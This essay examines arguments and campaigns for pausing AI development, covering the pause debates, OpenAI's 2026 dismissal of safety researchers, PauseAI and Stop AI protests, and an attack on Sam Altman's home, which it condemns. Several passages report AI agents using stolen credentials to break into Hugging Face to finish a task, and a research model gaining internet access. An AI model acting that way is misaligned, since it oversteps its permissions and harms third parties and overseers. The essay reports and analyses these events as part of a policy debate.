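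She also showed that racing can be a mistake even when the other side is racing. In one of her examples, AGI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. You can either race, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or put all your effort into safety, in which case you certainly lose but the winner gets half the benefit of your work. If risk falls in proportion to safety work, choosing safety cuts the chance of doom to 3.5 per cent. In her fuller model, that reduction was worth more than the chance of winning, even against a rival who was somewhat more likely to misuse the victory.

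Alexander had described the choice as whether to "cooperate" with the labs or "defect", and Grace objected to those words. She argued that demanding caution from researchers doesn't betray them, since they don't want to die either and have no right to endanger everyone else. If safety advocates expect the labs to retaliate, she wrote, they should say they are afraid of punishment and stop calling it betrayal. She added that billions of people have a stake in AI and no friendships at DeepMind to lose, so they could push for a slowdown while insiders kept their contacts. This last point seems to me the best answer to Alexander, although it assumes the labs would distinguish between insiders and campaigners.

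Finally, she thought people were too quick to dismiss a delay of a year or two. A year is eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that needs to go into something useful. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020, so a campaign that gains one year of delay may gain more.

### Would a pause backfire?

The argument became more practical in March 2023, when an open letter called on labs to pause training their largest models. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, held a debate about a pause. Nora Belrose, who worked at EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely.

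She argued, in part, that less careful developers would catch up. She did not expect every major government to sign a treaty, because each could gain so much by refusing or cheating. If the pause covered only some Western countries, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for labs elsewhere, illegal labs would rent computers abroad, and other governments would invest heavily while they had the chance. A worldwide pause also worried her, because the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

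Belrose's other main objection was that most proposals for a pause would halt the training of bigger models but not the development of better chips. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and labs could use all of it at once when the pause ended. AI might then improve so suddenly that nobody had time to notice faults in one system and correct them in the next. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of losing control of AI came from sudden jumps of this kind.

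The size of this effect depends heavily on the length of the pause. At her rate, six months adds only about 15 per cent, though better training methods would add more if research on smaller models continued. The jump would mostly bring AI to where it would have been anyway, but without the steps in between. Losing those steps should worry people who expect them to teach researchers how to make AI safe, while people who expect researchers to fail regardless lose little and gain the extra years.

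Belrose was firmly in the first group. She thought that alignment research needed powerful models to experiment on, and that it had achieved little before GPT-3 in 2020. She also thought that the research was going well, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could be much better aligned. The events of July 2026 count against that optimism. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for information they needed to finish a task. But the break-in also supports her view that alignment research needs powerful models, because it gave investigators a real incident to study, which nobody had before 2020.

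Another contributor, who worked at a lab, partly agreed with Belrose and proposed a conditional pause instead. Developers would carry on until a model failed an agreed test. They might have to stop, for instance, once a model could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80 per cent reliability. They could resume when they had good evidence that it was safe. Because the pause would start later, researchers would spend it studying more capable models. More people would support a conditional pause, since hardly anyone defends building a system that has just proved dangerous, and wider support would make it easier to enforce in many countries at once.

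One reply was that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the alarm before they start talking will be too late. This is a serious problem for a conditional pause, but governments could negotiate the conditions in advance. The bigger difficulty may be that somebody has to run the test and report the result, and the people best placed to do this work for the labs or depend on them for access.

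The same contributor opposed public pressure for any pause. They thought labs would respond with safety work that looked good to the public, and that some might replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. They also thought that quiet persuasion of labs and officials was already working, and that the best alignment research was happening inside the labs.

### Did the pessimists speed AI up?

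Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who said AI was immensely powerful and dangerous had mostly convinced others to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel donated to. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI a few months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. For years effective altruists also invited lab leaders to recruit at their conferences. Landau-Taylor expected their lobbying to have the same effect. If they persuaded the US government that AI would decide humanity's future, the government would develop AI for the military.

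Alexander also recounted much of this history, as evidence of how close the two sides were. It counts against cooperation, because the people who gave the labs money, introductions and recruits were cooperating with them. It counts less against lc's approach, which was to talk to people already building AGI and ask them to stop. Landau-Taylor's warning about the military is harder to dismiss, and applies mainly to people who appeal to governments.

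He also denied that delay would help. He wrote that advocates of a pause assume society will handle AGI better if it comes later, but American institutions have been getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would probably leave less competent people in charge. He preferred to put the effort into repairing institutions. Even if he is right about the decline, lc's most basic argument still holds, since people would be alive during the delay. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread also titled *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, gave another reason to want a delay. If AI is dangerous, it will probably do some limited damage before it does anything worse, and slower progress gives people longer to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face was an example of such limited damage.

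### Cooperation at OpenAI in 2026

Alexander had warned that a hostile campaign might cost safety advocates their teams inside the labs. OpenAI has since broken up several of its safety teams despite good relations with those advocates. It dissolved the team that Leike had co-led and another that worked on readiness for AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, in 2026 it also broke up the preparedness team, which existed to anticipate events like the Hugging Face break-in.

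On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were about as cooperative as a lab's critics can be. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing", adopted in *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees had signed by then.

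OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News noted that the company was no more specific. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo.

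The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month could get people fired the next, their former colleagues would have to guess what was allowed.

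Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules said. A company can have good reasons to restrict such information, and METR did get enough access to publish a detailed report on the break-in in August. But OpenAI decided how much access METR got and which employees could talk to it. Nobody outside the company could overrule those decisions, so safety advocates who rely on cooperation have little recourse when a lab changes its mind. Even so, the three researchers asked OpenAI to let outside safety monitors into the company, as it had promised, rather than to stop building AI.

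## How did campaigning against AI labs grow, and what has it achieved?

People outside the labs began campaigning for a halt in 2023, about a year after lc's essay. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

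No lab paused. Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so it may not have been ready to start anyway.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would enforce the ban by treaty and, if necessary, by bombing a data centre that broke it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that the problem should not be left to the labs, because some methods of control that work on today's systems would fail on much more intelligent ones, and people learn about such failures only through practice.

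MIRI changed its strategy the same year and explained the change in January 2024. It had begun in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, but later turned to alignment research. It had now lost hope that this research would succeed in time, and ordinary people had reacted more sensibly to the danger than it expected. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the majority leader had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. It still thought such efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but they looked better than any other plan it knew of.

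### How much of this came from lc?

Very little of this campaigning can be traced to lc. When a commenter in 2022 mentioned groups that were already doing outreach, lc asked whether those groups were trying to get DeepMind's employees to stop, and said that raising awareness in general was not the point. The letter, the article and MIRI's new strategy were aimed at governments or the public. The main organisers share lc's belief that delay is worthwhile, but none seems to have credited the essay.

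Many people had read lc's post. On LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page, it has more points than either Grace's essay or a copy of Yudkowsky's *Time* article. A LessWrong reviewer remembered a large shift towards slowing AI down, but dated it to around the time of Grace's essay in December 2022, eight months after lc's post. ChatGPT had come out three weeks before Grace's essay, so it is hard to credit either writer with much of the shift.

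### Protests at the labs

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 by opening a Discord server. Volunteers held weekly calls, handed out leaflets and wrote to politicians, and some started national groups. By mid-2026 PauseAI was active in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026). Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, worked for it unpaid for two years after a decade in deep learning. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

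PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country, and it uses protests mainly to show politicians that voters care. Da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but told the group she needed more public support. They think most briefings on AI risk fail because the politician believes the expert but notices that no voter has ever raised the subject, and so goes back to the issues voters do write in about.

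Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, preferred civil disobedience. In October 2024 its members planned to block the entrance to OpenAI's office by sitting in front of it, get arrested, and return when released. In court they would plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defence with mixed results. One organiser hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking the entrance, but did not think that this alone would stop AI. In a press release, the group put the chance that AGI would cause extinction above 99 per cent and suggested that AGI might arrive that year. The same organiser publicly disowned the claim about timing, and a sympathetic reader warned that the extinction figure would make the group look like cranks, since few experts believed it.

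The main actions at the labs have been small.

| Action | Target | Demand | Turnout | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI blockade, October 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | End the development of AGI | A handful | Police arrested some of the protesters |
| PauseAI protest, June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Keep a promise to report safety tests | About 60 | 60 policymakers signed an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive |
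| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | End the race; at DeepMind, agree to stop if other labs do | 3 | Neither company agreed |
| London march, February 2026 | AI companies generally | Pause AI development | 300 | No lab paused |
| Stop the AI Race, March 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Chief executives promise to pause if all the others do | A few dozen to 200 | No lab paused |

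Michaël Trazzi, one of the hunger strikers at DeepMind, went on to organise Stop the AI Race. Both times he asked for a promise to pause if every rival lab promised the same. The demand is clever because a lab can't reject it by saying that its rivals would carry on. But a lab gives up little by making the promise, and it delays nothing until every rival has made it too.

People who share the protesters' fears disagree about how the protesters come across. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* had watched a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck", and thought them juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships needed. Byrnes had earlier raised the same worry about lc's plan. An attendee at a PauseAI gathering wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that its strategy was more reasonable than expected. The programme included meetings, a protest and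 lobbying training, and local organisers described going back to the same politicians repeatedly.

### Has any lab slowed down?

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice, but it gave reasons other than campaigning. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The announcement followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman had blamed for a halt in training. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now does this training without live internet access and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

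Campaigners might have helped indirectly, by making it look worse for a lab to ignore such an incident. But OpenAI resumed once it had dealt with the immediate problem, whereas PauseAI wants training to stop until there is a treaty.

The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the whole field had stood still for the 11 days of OpenAI's second pause, it would have lost about a tenth of a doubling. For the best public models, which can manage tasks of up to 27 hours, that is less than two hours. By lc's reckoning even this delay is valuable, because 11 days are worth more than 200 million years of life to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent. But the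 other labs carried on, so the real delay was probably much smaller.

In March 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months, so AI sped up while the campaigns were growing. It might have sped up more without them, but the figures show no sign of this.

The labs do talk differently now. Da Rui and Fournes quote a statement in which Anthropic favoured giving the world "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI work. PauseAI wants that option too, but Anthropic's own researchers had worried about the race for years, and nothing suggests that protesters outside its office changed their minds.

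A reader of the same post raised a counterexample, the US administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. The reader suggested that if officials could do that without a mass movement, perhaps campaigners should focus on officials. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that one administration can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a treaty restricting both a powerful industry and the government's own ambitions would need lasting support. He seems right about the treaty, but that also means PauseAI's main benefit, if any, is still to come.

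### What protest has done elsewhere

The effects of a protest are hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by studying the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. It compares places where rain kept people at home with places that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The dry places had bigger rallies, and later a stronger local movement, more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress who voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote.

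This supports PauseAI's theory that large, visible protests change what politicians do. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters, a major party ready to take up its demands, and elections the following year. The three hundred people who marched in London have none of these advantages, and they were marching against companies, which don't stand for election.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Again using rainfall, he estimated that violence by protesters moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election. Civil rights protesters could show the public an injustice happening on camera, which is much harder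 to do with a future danger.

Climate protest is a closer match for that reason. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Stop AI's blockades could conceivably make PauseAI look moderate in the same way. But the study shows a correlation, and Friends of the Earth was a household name, whereas few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI. One supporter doubted that people could even tell PauseAI from PauseAI US.

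### The attack on Altman's home

In 2022, one of lc's readers warned that if people believe delaying AI by even an hour is a considerable moral victory, they may come to see some researchers as adversaries. The reader added that nonviolence was not the first thing that came to mind when they thought of Israel's resistance to Iran.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk that AI would end humanity, and officers reportedly found a manifesto that named other AI executives. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, who apparently had no connection to him, for shooting at the house. PauseAI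 said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Trying to kill people is wrong, and such attacks can't be defended as a way to delay AI either. Hurting an executive doesn't remove the models, the computers or the thousands of other employees, so it causes no delay. If Wasow's findings apply here at all, an attack would also turn voters against everyone who wants a pause.

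It is harder to say whether organised movements make violence more or less likely. Some campaigners have used reckless language. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that it had expelled one of its founders, who it said had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It had also warned the police and the companies, which nobody would be in a position to do about a stranger who had only read the same essays.

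Transformer argues that movements mostly channel anger, and that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before giving frightened people anything to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. PauseAI takes sensible precautions, making every member sign a code of conduct and reserving the right to withdraw its name from a local group. But the man accused of the attack had found PauseAI's server and could have volunteered, so having an outlet is evidently not always enough.

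### A mass movement or a small one?

Many people cheered the attack on social media, most of them with no links to the AI safety community. Dislike of AI is now much more common than fear of extinction. An NBC News poll found that AI had lower net favourability among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Campaigners therefore have to decide whether to work with people who are angry about jobs, data centres or their children's chatbots.

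Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He expects that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction risk, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as stopping new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He admits that the experts are not very good at talking to non-experts, and he has no solution.

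Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass some law on AI and that whoever turns up in numbers will shape it. He doesn't think rich technologists' conversations about extinction will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but he thinks jobs and surveillance might. He sees these issues as symptoms of the same problem, a few executives whom nobody can hold to account.

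PauseAI is trying to attract people with varied concerns while keeping its message focused on extinction, with mixed success. A director of its Australian branch estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other issues, but said the branch always returns to extinction when it meets politicians. An attendee at the London march reported that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The attendee also disputed PauseAI's claim that the march won over people who had come about present-day harms to supporting a pause, because the organisers had agreed on that demand beforehand. Another person, who had spent about a year at PauseAI, initially favoured recruiting people by appealing to whatever worried them, but later gave up the idea.

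Honesty is another difficulty. The LessWrong reviewer who had noticed the shift towards slowing AI down approved of the goal but disliked many of the arguments that now won support for it. The reviewer thought that anyone who opposes AI because it will eliminate jobs or spread disinformation should also oppose many other technologies, which the reviewer didn't. The reviewer still thought alliances were probably worthwhile, but found it hard to take part in them without blurring one's own beliefs.

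Even a campaign with a consistent message could lose control of the regulation it brings about. Under da Rui and Fournes's post, one commenter passed on a warning about the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress set it up to protect Americans from the railway companies, which may then have used it against their competitors. In the same way, the big labs might accept a ban on dangerous AI research, secure an exemption for their own "safety" work, and shut everyone else down. Another commenter replied that this would at least mean less of a race. Alexander had been willing to accept a few big companies working on AGI very slowly, so this outcome would suit him only if somebody made them go slowly.

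PauseAI is short of money. In mid-2026 it had enough to last until October, and a donation was then expected to add two months. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, over a hundred times what PauseAI had spent in three years.
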